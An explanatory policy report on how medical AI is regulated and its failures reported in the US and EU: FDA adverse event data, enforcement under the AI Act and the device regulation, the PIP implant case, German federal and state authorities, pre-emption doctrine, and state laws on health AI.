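*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined reports to the FDA about AI devices from 2010 to 2023, and found 943 linked to a list of 823 devices. More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five products, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. One of the two main products identifies microbes grown from patients' samples, and the other measures blood glucose through a phone app. The products with the most reports may not be worse than others,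 since their manufacturers may report more diligently, and the FDA does not record how often people use each device.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* used a different list, of 691 devices, and found 489 reports about 36 of them. The reports covered 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. The FDA had authorised more than 1,451 AI devices by the end of 2025, according to Conteh and colleagues, and these counts don't show whether most of them very rarely cause harm or most of the harm goes unreported.

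Reports often lack basic facts. In the sample that Babic and colleagues studied, the location of the event was missing from every report, the date from 32% and the reporter's occupation from 30%. In the wider set of device reports, the figures were 90%, 22% and 13%. Location matters more for AI than for a syringe, because the same model can work well in one hospital and badly in another.

The software version is also hard to establish. The FDA's form has fields for details such as model, lot and serial numbers, which suit a pacemaker better than a program that changes several times a year. *From model failure to system harm*, a review of AI safety in healthcare, cites a study in which 44.9% of the radiology AI devices that the FDA had authorised had received software updates.

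Reports are also unreliable about the part that AI played. Babic and colleagues found two reports classed as deaths, both about the glucose monitor, but neither described the device as the cause. Another report recorded an injury after heart software missed a problem, but the company traced the mistake to a human analyst. Faults can also be easy to overlook among hundreds of reports. A system for monitoring hospital patients remotely had only two reports, and in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people, which is close to the fault in the sepsis example.

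Some faults cannot appear in a report on one patient. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, when only 30 of them have the disease. The estimates are badly wrong, but no single result proves it, because some patients with an 80% chance of disease will be healthy. Errors that mainly affect one ethnic or age group also look like ordinary mistakes until somebody compares the groups, and the FDA's reports do not provide the data for that.

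In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched for 903 AI devices in FDA reports and in published safety notices from regulators in 18 European countries. They found 36 devices only in the FDA reports, 25 only in the European notices, 16 in both and 826 in neither. Some of the mismatch is expected because not every device is sold in Europe and the team had to match products by name.

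Companies had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, and 22 of those 43 had no report or notice in either source. Either the information that led to those 22 recalls came from somewhere else, such as the developer's own tests, or the search missed the reports. In both cases, an outsider watching the public databases would have had no warning. Ong and colleagues write that such searches are hard partly because most regulators' databases do not mark which devices use AI.

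### A hypothetical calculation

Nobody has measured how many AI errors get from the ward to a regulator, so the figures here are hypothetical. Suppose the faulty update to the sepsis alert causes 500 errors across a country's hospitals. Staff notice 200 of them and record 100. Hospitals and developers report 20 of the recorded errors to the upper level, and 10 of those reports can be linked to the right software version.

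500 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 10

Staff notice 200 errors and record 100. The upper level receives 20 reports and can use 10 of them, which is 5% of the original errors. The last column of this table shows how many reports would be usable if one step worked perfectly and the others stayed the same.

| Step | Hypothetical rate | Reform that would change it | Usable reports if this step were perfect |
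|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the error | 40% | Hospitals compare the software's output with later diagnoses | 25 |
| Recording it | 50% | Incident forms ask whether software was involved | 20 |
| Sending it to the upper level | 20% | Hospitals must report, and states must forward what they receive | 50 |
| Linking it to a version | 50% | Reports must give the software version | 20 |

Improving the weakest step would bring the largest gain, and here that is the step between the two levels of government. A reporting duty like Australia's targets this step. But even if hospitals sent every record, the 400 errors that staff had missed or not written down would still go unreported. Chance plays a large part in whether errors are noticed. In one of the TGA's examples, scanning software measures a cancer wrongly and doctors overtreat the patient. They discover the error only because the patient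 has a minor car accident and another hospital repeats the scan.

In practice, reports would not be lost this evenly. Staff are more likely to notice and report a death than a short delay, so the reports that reach the agency would make the typical error look more severe than it is. Ten reports might also be enough. If several hospitals described the same fault in the same version within a month, an investigator would have a strong lead, but the agency would learn almost nothing from ten entries that read "antibiotics delayed".

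Babic and colleagues want the FDA to collect information that does not depend on anyone noticing an individual error. Developers would report every quarter whether they had significantly changed the training data or the conditions of use had changed, and would check whether similar patients received similar results. This would help with the version problem and with faults that show up only across many patients. But Babic and colleagues accept that the FDA would be relying on developers, who may not know that the patients in a particular hospital have changed.

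One argument against asking clinicians for more reports is that they already have too many to write. Health practitioners told Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration that they report to internal systems, professional associations, registries and coroners. Australia responded by letting hospitals extract data from their existing incident systems in batches. This saves staff time, but it also carries vague ward entries into the national database.

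### Software outside the reporting systems

All of these reports cover only medical devices, so errors by an AI scribe that only drafts notes may never enter any of the databases. Errors by some software that is legally a device may also be missing, because the FDA uses its discretion not to enforce device requirements for that software. Even when a scribe qualifies as a device, Australia's reporting duty for hospitals does not apply to general practices, where many doctors use scribes.

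The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents with AI systems covers high-risk systems, and a simple AI scribe is normally not one. Some laws also require developers of frontier AI to report serious incidents, but the company that sells a scribe often builds it on another company's model. A doctor who caught a scribe's mistake could correct the note and complain to the supplier. A hospital could log the error in its own incident system, but usually no rule would require it to send that entry to a product regulator.

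## One European law enforced by many national authorities

In the European Union, a report that a medical AI system has harmed somebody goes to the device authority of one member state. That authority enforces the same rules as the authorities in the other 26, because an EU regulation applies directly in every member state. But the authorities differ in size, expertise and willingness to act, and most member states missed the deadline for appointing the authorities that the AI Act requires. Oversight can therefore have gaps even though the rules are uniform, and a gap in one country can affect patients in others, because a product that passes its checks in one member state may be sold in all of them.

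### From the manufacturer to the Commission

Suppose a company in Portugal develops software that marks possible tumours on chest scans. The device regulation puts such software in class IIa or higher, so the company cannot certify it alone. Five parties then share responsibility.

1. The company tests the software, compiles a technical file and chooses a notified body, the assessor that checks higher-risk devices. The notified body may be in any member state, and the company pays its fees.
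2. The notified body audits the company's quality management system and examines the file. If the product passes, it issues a certificate that lasts up to five years, and the company can sell the software throughout the Union.
3. A notifying authority in the notified body's own country designates that body and supervises it.
4. A market surveillance authority in each country checks products on sale there. It can demand documents, inspect the company and order a correction or recall.
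5. The Commission mainly settles disagreements. If the Portuguese authority restricts the software, it must tell the Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within two months, the others must take matching measures. If somebody objects, the Commission evaluates the restriction.

No public authority has to examine the software before hospitals start using it. A Danish hospital could buy it based on a certificate from a Dutch notified body, which Danish officials do not supervise.

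From August 2028, the AI Act will use the same chain of oversight for medical devices. The notified body will check compliance with the Act's requirements during the device assessment, and the device authority will enforce them unless a member state chooses another authority. The Act's procedure for dangerous systems will not apply where the device regulation has an equivalent one.

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) contrasts the Act's enforcement with that of data protection law, under which national authorities must handle cross-border cases together through a "one-stop shop". The European AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, can only advise and coordinate.

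### The PIP breast implants

The chain failed badly in the case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of silicone breast implants. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, as its notified body. TÜV Rheinland approved the company's quality system and a design file that specified a medical-grade gel. PIP then filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone. At least 300,000 women around the world received PIP implants.

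TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced each visit, so staff had time to hide the industrial gel. It did not examine the company's business records or have the implants inspected. A patient who later sued argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel.

French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing, and the French authority took them off the market. The FDA had inspected PIP's factory ten years earlier and sent the company a warning letter about faults in its saline implants, but PIP kept its European certificate. In 2013 a French court sentenced the founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

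The affected women then received different advice depending on where they lived. In December 2011 the French government recommended removing even unruptured implants as a precaution. A few weeks later, British experts found too little evidence to recommend routine removal. The United Kingdom was still a member state, so both governments were responding to the same product under the same certificate.

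The patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice. In 2017 the court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look at business records. But a notified body with evidence that a device might not comply had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but it left to national law whether a patient could claim damages from one.

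The ruling interpreted a 1993 directive that the EU was already replacing. In 2013 the Commission had recommended unannounced audits and tightened the rules for designating notified bodies. The 2017 device regulation went further, and notified bodies must now audit each manufacturer without warning at least once every five years and test samples during the visit. Before a member state can designate a notified body, a joint team must assess it, normally one expert from the Commission and two from other member states. This makes the EU less dependent on one country's judgement.

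Under the stricter rules, notified bodies could not process applications in time, so in 2023 the EU gave manufacturers of many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to obtain new certificates.

A surprise visit to an office would reveal little about software, so the AI Act relies more on access to data and models. A notified body can examine the training and test data and run its own tests. If all other checks are insufficient, it can ask for access to the model. The European Union's 2026 amendment clarifies that notified bodies must check the developer's quality management system under the Act and keep auditing it.

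### Two sets of rules for one product

The device regulation and the AI Act both require risk management, a quality management system, technical documentation and monitoring after sale. The Act adds requirements on matters such as training data, automatic logs and human oversight. The amendment's preamble gives risks specific to AI, including bias and unpredictable behaviour, as the reason for these additions. A developer may use one quality management system for both laws.

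The Commission must decide by 2 August 2027 which overlapping duties to reduce. Its decision could change the requirements considerably, because the duties it can limit include those on training data and human oversight. Parliament or the Council of member state governments can veto the decision within three months. Developers will then have less than a year to adapt before the requirements start.

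The Commission will write AI requirements into the machinery regulation, and most of the AI Act will no longer apply to machines directly. But medical devices will stay under both the AI Act and medical device law. Leal, Kohan and Yap (2026) found in *Harnessing AI for Health and Economic Competitiveness* that the people they consulted disagreed about folding the AI rules into device law. Some wanted the simplification, while others feared it would move gaps from one law to the other without closing them.

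Whether a product is a medical device can also determine whether an EU or a national authority supervises it. The exclusive powers of the Commission's AI Office do not cover medical devices. The AI Office would therefore supervise a health chatbot built on its developer's own model, unless the chatbot is a medical device, in which case a national authority would. The developer makes the first judgement about whether its chatbot is a medical device, which gives it some influence over who supervises the product.

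### How many member states have appointed authorities

The AI Act required each member state to appoint a notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority by 2 August 2025. In *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, Pinto (2025) found that, a week before the deadline, 21 of the 27 member states had not submitted an implementing law and 13 had not announced their authorities. Among the other 14, the Bulgarian and German plans did not have their governments' endorsement.

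Each member state must also name one authority as its single point of contact. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists them. On 15 April 2026, more than eight months after the deadline, it listed eight: those of Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. The Commission marked the last three as awaiting a final national decision, which left five of 27 entries complete. The entries for France and Germany, the two largest member states, were blank.

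The Commission's list understates progress somewhat. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that tracks the Act, reported on 17 June 2026 that nine member states had appointed both kinds of authority, including Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, whose entries on the Commission's list were blank in April. Another 12 had made part of the decision, and six had appointed nobody. Germany's law took effect in July, bringing the number with both to at least ten.

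Medical AI has a responsible authority even where an entry is blank. Every member state already has a device authority, which the Act makes responsible for AI in devices by default. The country may still lack a national law that sets fines for breaches of the Act, or an office that coordinates the device authority with others. The gap is wider for AI that is not a device, because there may be no existing authority to take responsibility for it.

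If a member state misses the deadline, the Commission can take it to court through an infringement procedure. In autumn 2025 the law firm DLA Piper said such proceedings were widely expected. Lawmakers instead cited the late authorities as one reason to postpone the high-risk requirements. The delay in some countries therefore also postponed protection for patients in countries that had met the deadline.

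### The French, Irish and German models

| | Who supervises AI in medical devices | Who coordinates | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | ANSM, the medicines and devices agency | DGCCRF, the consumer protection and anti-fraud directorate | Still a bill in June 2026 |
| Ireland | Health Products Regulatory Authority | The enterprise minister, then a new National AI Office | In law since 2025 |
| Germany | Existing device authorities, many of them run by the federal states | Bundesnetzagentur | In law since July 2026 |

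France plans to divide enforcement by sector. According to DLA Piper, the data protection authority would, for example, enforce the ban on emotion recognition at work, and ANSM would handle medical devices. Ireland has similarly divided the work among 15 existing bodies, and its National AI Office was due to take over coordination by August 2026. Cyprus, by contrast, made its Commissioner of Communications the notifying authority, market surveillance authority and contact point.

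The advantage of using existing device regulators is that they already know the manufacturers and can recall products. But most have little experience testing AI models, and a coordinator with that experience may know little about medicine. Joint decisions also take longer if the regulator and the coordinator wait for each other.

Leal and colleagues compared France, Germany, Italy and Spain and call coordination between AI authorities and device regulators the "defining challenge" for enforcement. They found that none of the four countries had tested its model in practice, and they recommend joint exercises with hypothetical cases before the authorities have to enforce the requirements together. Roche and Philips, which both sell medical devices, funded the report, so its support for simpler rules deserves some caution. The finding about testing is easier to accept, since the requirements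 do not yet apply.

### Germany's division between federal and state authorities

Germany's 16 states supervise device manufacturers within their borders. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM) assesses reports of serious incidents from the whole country. The ZLG, an office the states run jointly, designates notified bodies, including TÜV Rheinland.

Germany's new AI law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), builds on this division. It makes the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for energy, telecommunications, post and railways, the market surveillance authority for AI unless the law provides otherwise. For AI in products such as medical devices, the existing federal or state product authorities do this work instead. The states also supervise their own public bodies' use of AI.

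The Bundesrat (2026), which represents the state governments in federal lawmaking, had instead wanted the Bundesnetzagentur to supervise AI in products as well. The AI Act allows member states to choose this. The Bundesrat argued that the draft created duplicate structures at the federal and state levels, and that the principle of "one authority, one product" was a mistake here. It also warned that parallel teams overseeing AI in the states' own public bodies would compete for scarce specialists and might apply the law differently. It foresaw up to 16 authorities judging the same program when all the states' tax offices share it.

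The federal parliament kept the division. It passed the law on 11 June, and the Bundesrat consented on 10 July (Simmons & Simmons, *The German AI Act Implementing Law*, 2026). *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* (Pappelbaum, 2026) reports that an attempt to send the bill to the two chambers' mediation committee had failed. The Bundesnetzagentur took up its new role on 29 July (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026), almost a year after the European deadline.

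Suppose a company in Bavaria makes the sepsis alert and a public university hospital in Hamburg uses it. After a faulty update, these bodies could all be involved.

| Question | Responsible body |
|---|---|
| Did the company follow the device and AI rules? | The Bavarian device authority |
| Is the reported incident serious, and what caused it? | BfArM, a federal body |
| Did the hospital use and monitor the alert properly? | Hamburg's authorities |
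| Did the notified body check the product properly? | The ZLG, if the notified body is German |
| Who handles a complaint that goes to the wrong office? | The Bundesnetzagentur, which forwards it |

Germany has tried to connect these bodies. The Bundesnetzagentur's complaints office must pass a complaint to the responsible authority and tell the complainant where it has gone. A coordination centre at the agency offers expertise to state authorities that ask for it and works towards uniform interpretations of the Act. It may, but need not, set up a committee of federal and state authorities. As the single point of contact, the agency collects all the authorities' details and passes them to the Commission, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact*.

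None of this lets the centre overrule a state authority. The Bundesrat wanted the centre to study a binding "one checks for all" rule, under which the other authorities would accept one authority's assessment, but the published law does not give the centre that task. Two states could therefore reach different conclusions about similar products, as two member states can, and the manufacturer might have to argue its case twice.

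### The shortage of notified bodies for AI

Leal and colleagues count 51 notified bodies under the device regulation as of October 2025. To become notified bodies under the AI Act as well, these organisations must show that they have staff who understand AI technology and data science. AI developers and the authorities also want to hire such people.

The total also overstates how many notified bodies could assess a given product. The amendment to the AI Act introduces codes that define what each body may assess. Separate codes cover machine learning on images and video, machine learning on text, generative AI, and emerging types such as AI agents. A body with the code for images could assess software for reading scans but not necessarily a chatbot that suggests treatments.

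To avoid delays in getting products to market, lawmakers let existing device notified bodies check the AI requirements before being designated under the Act. The authority that designated them for devices must already have assessed their independence and competence against the Act's standards. They must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028, about six months before the requirements start to apply to medical devices.

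How long this interim power lasts is unclear. The amendment's preamble gives it 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end before the requirements begin, but the binding article sets only a deadline for applications. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes the power as covering the period when notified bodies await formal designation, which makes more practical sense. If the 18 months are a strict limit, a notified body that applied late could be unable to certify AI devices when developers most need it.

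The amendment also allows a single application to cover both laws, but only if the device regulation sets up a procedure for it. The authority that designates notified bodies for devices will handle this application by default, which should help in countries that have not appointed a notifying authority for AI. Other member states can still object to a designation, as Zenner notes, and the home country can suspend or withdraw it if the notified body stops meeting the requirements.

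Another way to relieve the shortage is to send notified bodies less work. Leal and colleagues describe proposals to change Rule 11 of the device regulation so that some software moves into a lower class. That would shorten the queue, but software that moved into class I would usually also fall outside the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

| Date | What happens |
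|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment takes effect, and device notified bodies gain their interim power |
| 1 August 2027 | The Commission's guidelines on combining the Act with product law are due |
| 2 August 2027 | The Commission's decision on overlapping duties is due |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements start for the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as triage of emergency patients |
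| 28 January 2028 | Device notified bodies must have applied for designation under the Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements start for medical devices that need a notified body |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

The original date for medical devices was 2 August 2027, so developers have gained a year. Triage software that is also a medical device belongs to two of the groups in this timetable. The amendment specifies that developers of such software follow the device procedure, but it sets no separate starting date for products in both groups.

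The device regulation continues to apply in the meantime, so nobody may sell an uncertified scan reader. Patients must wait for the additional protection, such as checks on whether the training data represented people like them. The wait may be longer for software already on sale before August 2028.

### The case for national enforcement

National authorities are close to the companies and hospitals they supervise, which helped in the PIP case. French inspectors entered a factory in their own country and found what a foreign assessor, TÜV Rheinland, had missed in eight visits. This was partly because of how TÜV Rheinland worked, since it could also have come unannounced and asked for invoices. But a national authority also receives reports from local surgeons and can send an inspector within days.

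Language is also a practical reason for national enforcement. The EU has 24 official languages, and nurses, patients and small companies write reports, complaints and records in their own. An AI scribe or symptom checker may work well in English but poorly in Latvian, and an inspector who does not speak Latvian would be unlikely to notice.

Lawmakers left medical devices out of the AI Office's exclusive powers because of existing expertise. Under the amendment's preamble, national authorities should remain responsible in cases with "specific sectoral supervision". The AI Office also depends on national help with the systems it does supervise. If a company obstructs an inspection, the authorities of that member state must assist, with the police if necessary. The AI Office must ask for a judge's permission to enter the premises where national law requires it.

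These arguments apply better to inspecting a factory or hospital than to evaluating a model. Testing scan-reading software takes the same skills in Lisbon as in Helsinki, and few countries have many people with those skills. The Act partly allows for this by creating a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, whom national authorities can consult and may have to pay. Proximity also matters less when a company outside the Union runs its software on distant servers. Each national authority is then close only to the hospitals and patients in its own country, not to the developer, and may see too few errors to recognise a fault that affects all 27 member states.

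## When upper-level law blocks lower-level rules

A Latvian authority that doubts a scan reader's certificate can investigate the product, but EU law prevents the Latvian parliament from simply requiring every scan reader to pass an extra Latvian test. Lawyers call this pre-emption, which means that upper-level law displaces lower-level law on the same matter. Pre-emption can spare developers from contradictory rules, but it can also leave a gap in oversight if the upper level blocks the lower level's rules and puts nothing effective in their place.

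In the United States, Congress can pre-empt state law expressly, as it did for medical devices. Without an express clause, a court may still find that a state law conflicts with a federal one, because a company cannot obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. A court may also find that Congress regulated a whole field so completely that it left the states no room. A federal agency can pre-empt state law by regulation, but only within the powers Congress gave it.

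### Floors and ceilings

Lower levels may exceed an upper-level rule that is a floor, but not one that is a ceiling. The US federal minimum wage is a floor, because states may set a higher one. The device statute is a ceiling, because it blocks a state requirement "in addition to" the federal one even if the requirement would make patients safer. Thomason and colleagues call the federal device standard a national "floor" because it guarantees a minimum everywhere, but it also stops states from requiring more.

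Whether an upper-level standard is a floor or a ceiling affects how well patients are protected. With no upper-level rule, patients have the protection of their own state's standard. Under a floor, they have the stricter of the two standards, and under a ceiling, they have the upper-level standard. If five states have standards with strictness 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the upper level sets a standard of 1, protection in the five states is 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3 under a floor and 1 in every state under a ceiling.

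| State's own standard | No upper-level rule | Floor at 1 | Ceiling at 1 | States blocked, upper level at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1 | 0 |

A floor never lowers anyone's protection. The ceiling at 1 helps patients in the two states with no rules and hurts those in the two strictest states, so the average falls slightly. A ceiling at 2 would raise the average to 2, which is higher than the average under the floor at 1. An industry may accept a stricter national standard like this if Congress stops the states from adding to it. The last column has no such bargain, because the upper level blocks the states without setting rules of its own, which takes protection from three states and gives none to the other two.

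The arithmetic treats protection as a single number, although a duty to tell patients about AI and a duty to test it for bias are different kinds of protection. It leaves out the burden on developers who have to satisfy five sets of rules and the harm to patients who lose a useful product because a standard is too strict. It also gives every state equal weight. If the strictest state had half the population and the others an eighth each, the average with no upper-level rule would be almost 1.9, and a ceiling at 1 would look much worse.

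One state's rules can also affect other states. A developer may build one version of its product to satisfy the strictest state and sell it everywhere, so patients in states with no rules benefit too. A strict standard has little effect if the state has nobody who can examine a model.

### How Congress came to pre-empt state device rules

Before 1976, as Thomason and colleagues describe, the FDA had to sue separately in different states to remove a device from sale, and persuade each court that the device was legally a "drug". In the 1940s and 1950s, Ruth Drown sold a radio instrument that she claimed could treat anything from minor complaints to terminal illness. One woman relied on it for years to treat her breast cancer and died of the disease.

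A bill to require approval of medical devices before sale accompanied the 1962 drug reforms, but the thalidomide disaster had turned Congress's attention to drugs and the device bill failed. The Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive, later caused pelvic infections, infertility and deaths. More than 200,000 women filed claims and the manufacturer went bankrupt. Most claimants received about $750 to $2,000.

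California required manufacturers to follow good manufacturing practice, undergo inspections and get the state's own approval, but many other states did little. This left honest manufacturers with conflicting demands and let dishonest ones sell where nobody checked.

In 1969 President Nixon called for a study of the problem. The resulting committee, under Theodore Cooper of the National Institutes of Health, recommended sorting medical devices by risk and passing a national law to keep states from imposing conflicting rules. Before Congress acted, the FDA inventoried about 8,000 devices from 1,100 manufacturers and began to classify them. President Ford signed the Medical Device Amendments in 1976.

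Congress therefore created federal approval and blocked state approval in the same Act. The Act also let the FDA exempt state requirements that were stricter than the federal ones or that compelling local conditions made necessary. The House committee behind the bill had cited California's rules as an example of what a state should be able to keep. The FDA nevertheless refused to exempt California's approval scheme, which then lapsed.

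### *Lohr* and *Riegel*

The statute blocks state "requirements" on devices, and the Supreme Court had to decide what that word covers. Its two main decisions depended on how the device had reached the market. The riskiest devices need "premarket approval", which requires the manufacturer to show that the device is safe and effective. Most others need only "510(k) clearance", for which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

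Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery in 1990 when her pacemaker failed. She sued Medtronic under Florida law, and the company argued that a jury's verdict would impose a state requirement different from the federal ones. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). The wire connecting the pacemaker to her heart had reached the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the FDA found only that it was equivalent to an older wire. This type of review took 20 hours on average, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval. Federal rules on manufacturing and labelling applied to devices in general, so there was no specific federal requirement for the wire that Florida law could contradict.

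*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) reached the opposite result. A balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery during an operation in 1996. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, which forbids a manufacturer to make changes that affect safety without the agency's permission. The court held 8–1 that the approval imposed requirements specific to the device and that duties under state injury law were also "requirements", so the federal statute blocked Riegel's claims. States may still award damages for breaking a duty that matches a federal one, but the decision left many injured patients without a claim.

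Federal law is therefore most likely to block state rules on the devices that the FDA has reviewed most closely. Most AI devices have reached the US market through 510(k) clearance, a less demanding review, so a state rule probably has a better chance of surviving for software that reads scans than for an implanted defibrillator. This is uncertain because the FDA attaches "special controls", such as particular performance tests, to many types of AI device, and courts have disagreed about whether such controls are specific enough to displace state law.

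The federal device statute limits state regulation only of products that meet its definition of a device, so the 2016 Cures Act left states free to regulate the decision support software it excluded from that definition. Thomason and colleagues object that a wellness product that needs no FDA review may still have to comply with every state's AI law.

### State laws on medical AI, 2024 to 2026

The states have used this freedom mostly to regulate how people use AI, not whether it works. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) counts more than 280 health-related state AI bills that year. By the summer, governors in 20 states had signed 29 of them.

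Many of these laws concern insurers, which use software to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. A 2024 California law requires a doctor or another qualified professional to make any decision to refuse cover on those grounds. In 2026 Alabama, Colorado, Georgia and Minnesota also barred insurers from using AI alone to refuse cover for treatment. Indiana and Illinois passed laws requiring a doctor to oversee any AI system used for "downcoding", in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one billed. The Illinois law takes effect in 2028.

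Pre-emption under an older federal law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, limits the reach of the insurer laws. States may regulate insurance companies but not employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves, and most Americans with insurance through their jobs are in these self-funded plans. The state standards therefore do not apply to these plans. Federal law requires the plans to have a procedure for claims and appeals, but it has no specific rule on AI.

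States cannot regulate the federal government's own insurance either. Since January 2026, contractors for CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, have used AI to review requests for certain treatments in six states, in a trial called WISeR. CMS found that the contractor in Washington State was missing the 72-hour limit for decisions. In May, Congress's auditors concluded that CMS should have submitted the trial to Congress as a rule before starting it. Both findings came from the federal government, which also runs the trial.

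Other state laws require disclosure. Under another 2024 California law, clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about their health must say that AI produced the message and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message. In 2026 Louisiana and Rhode Island began to require providers to tell patients when AI records or documents a visit. These laws cover the AI scribes that device regulators in all three systems may not regulate, but patients who know about a scribe still cannot judge its accuracy.

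The third group of laws covers chatbots and therapy. Seven states passed eight chatbot laws in 2026, six of which require operators to ensure that their systems can detect signs of suicidal intent or another mental health crisis and respond appropriately. Colorado, Georgia and Idaho also forbid chatbots to pose as mental health professionals. Colorado and Maine followed a 2025 Illinois law that lets therapists use AI only for administrative or supplementary support and keeps them responsible for its output.

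Colorado's AI Act of 2024 came closest to product regulation. It required developers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and deployers to assess the impact of those systems. In May 2026, before the act took effect, the legislature replaced it with a law that drops both duties. The new law exempts devices regulated by the FDA and exempts health care providers from most of its provisions.

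### Attempts to displace state AI law

Since 2025, Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration have tried repeatedly to override state AI laws. They have offered very different amounts of federal regulation in return.

| Date | Attempt | Federal rules offered instead | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Ten-year ban on state AI regulation in the budget bill | None | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
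| Late 2025 | Similar ban in the annual defence bill | None | Congress left it out |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive order | None directly | In force, but cannot itself repeal a state law |
| 20 March 2026 | White House legislative framework | A light national standard, with no new rule-making agency | Not law |
| 4 June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act | Safety plans and audits for large developers | Became the basis of a narrower bill |
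| 1 July 2026 | Proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission | Existing consumer protection law | Still a proposal |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Transparency, audits and incident reports | Its Democratic sponsor is rewriting it |

The first attempt to stop states from regulating AI was in the budget bill that passed the House, and it would have covered every aspect of AI for ten years. Thomason and colleagues, who favour pre-emption in health care, say the bill's drafters did not explicitly consider what this would mean for patients. The Senate voted against the ban on 1 July 2025. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, recounts how the White House then tried to put the same ban into the defence bill.

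When that failed, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes its two main tools. The order creates a Department of Justice task force whose "sole responsibility" is challenging state AI laws in court, and it denies states with "onerous" AI laws access to part of a federal broadband fund. The president also told the Commerce Department to publish an evaluation of state laws by 11 March 2026. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), only the Department of Justice met its deadline, and Manatt Health found that the evaluation had not appeared by the summer.

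An executive order instructs federal agencies and can't invalidate a state law. Under the Constitution, only federal law made within proper authority displaces state law, and Congress had given the president no such authority over AI. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this argument within days of the order. The order relies instead on lawsuits and money, which can lead a state to back down without a court ruling against it.

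Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its AI Act on 9 April 2026, and the Department of Justice joined the case on 24 April. The department argued that the Act breached the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it would push developers to take account of race and sex. It did not argue that federal law pre-empted the Act, and without a federal AI statute it would have had little basis for that claim. On 27 April a federal court halted enforcement of the Act while the case continued. Governor Polis signed a law replacing the Act on 14 May, before any court had ruled on the arguments.

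The lawsuit was one of several causes. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original law in 2024, the legislature had tried several times to amend it, and a working group had agreed on the new text. Still, the state dropped most of one of the country's highest standards for AI, and no federal standard replaced it.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the ban on deceptive trade practices, proposed a policy statement that described a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to pre-empt state law. The statement would not be a binding regulation even if the commission adopts it, and a court would decide for itself whether the state and federal laws conflict.

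The March framework urged Congress to override state laws on developers' liability and to avoid creating a new regulator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). The framework did not change any law, as the law firm Morgan Lewis noted in *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026).

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, then drafted the 269-page Great American AI Act, which would have required large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. In exchange, it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation, objected that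 the bill would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum.

The draft would have left most state health laws in force, because it exempted any law on the use or deployment of AI. That covers the rules on insurers, therapists and disclosure to patients. But it would have blocked a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data, which a hospital choosing an AI scribe might want. The federal duties offered in exchange deal with risks such as the death of more than 50 people, not with errors in clinical notes.

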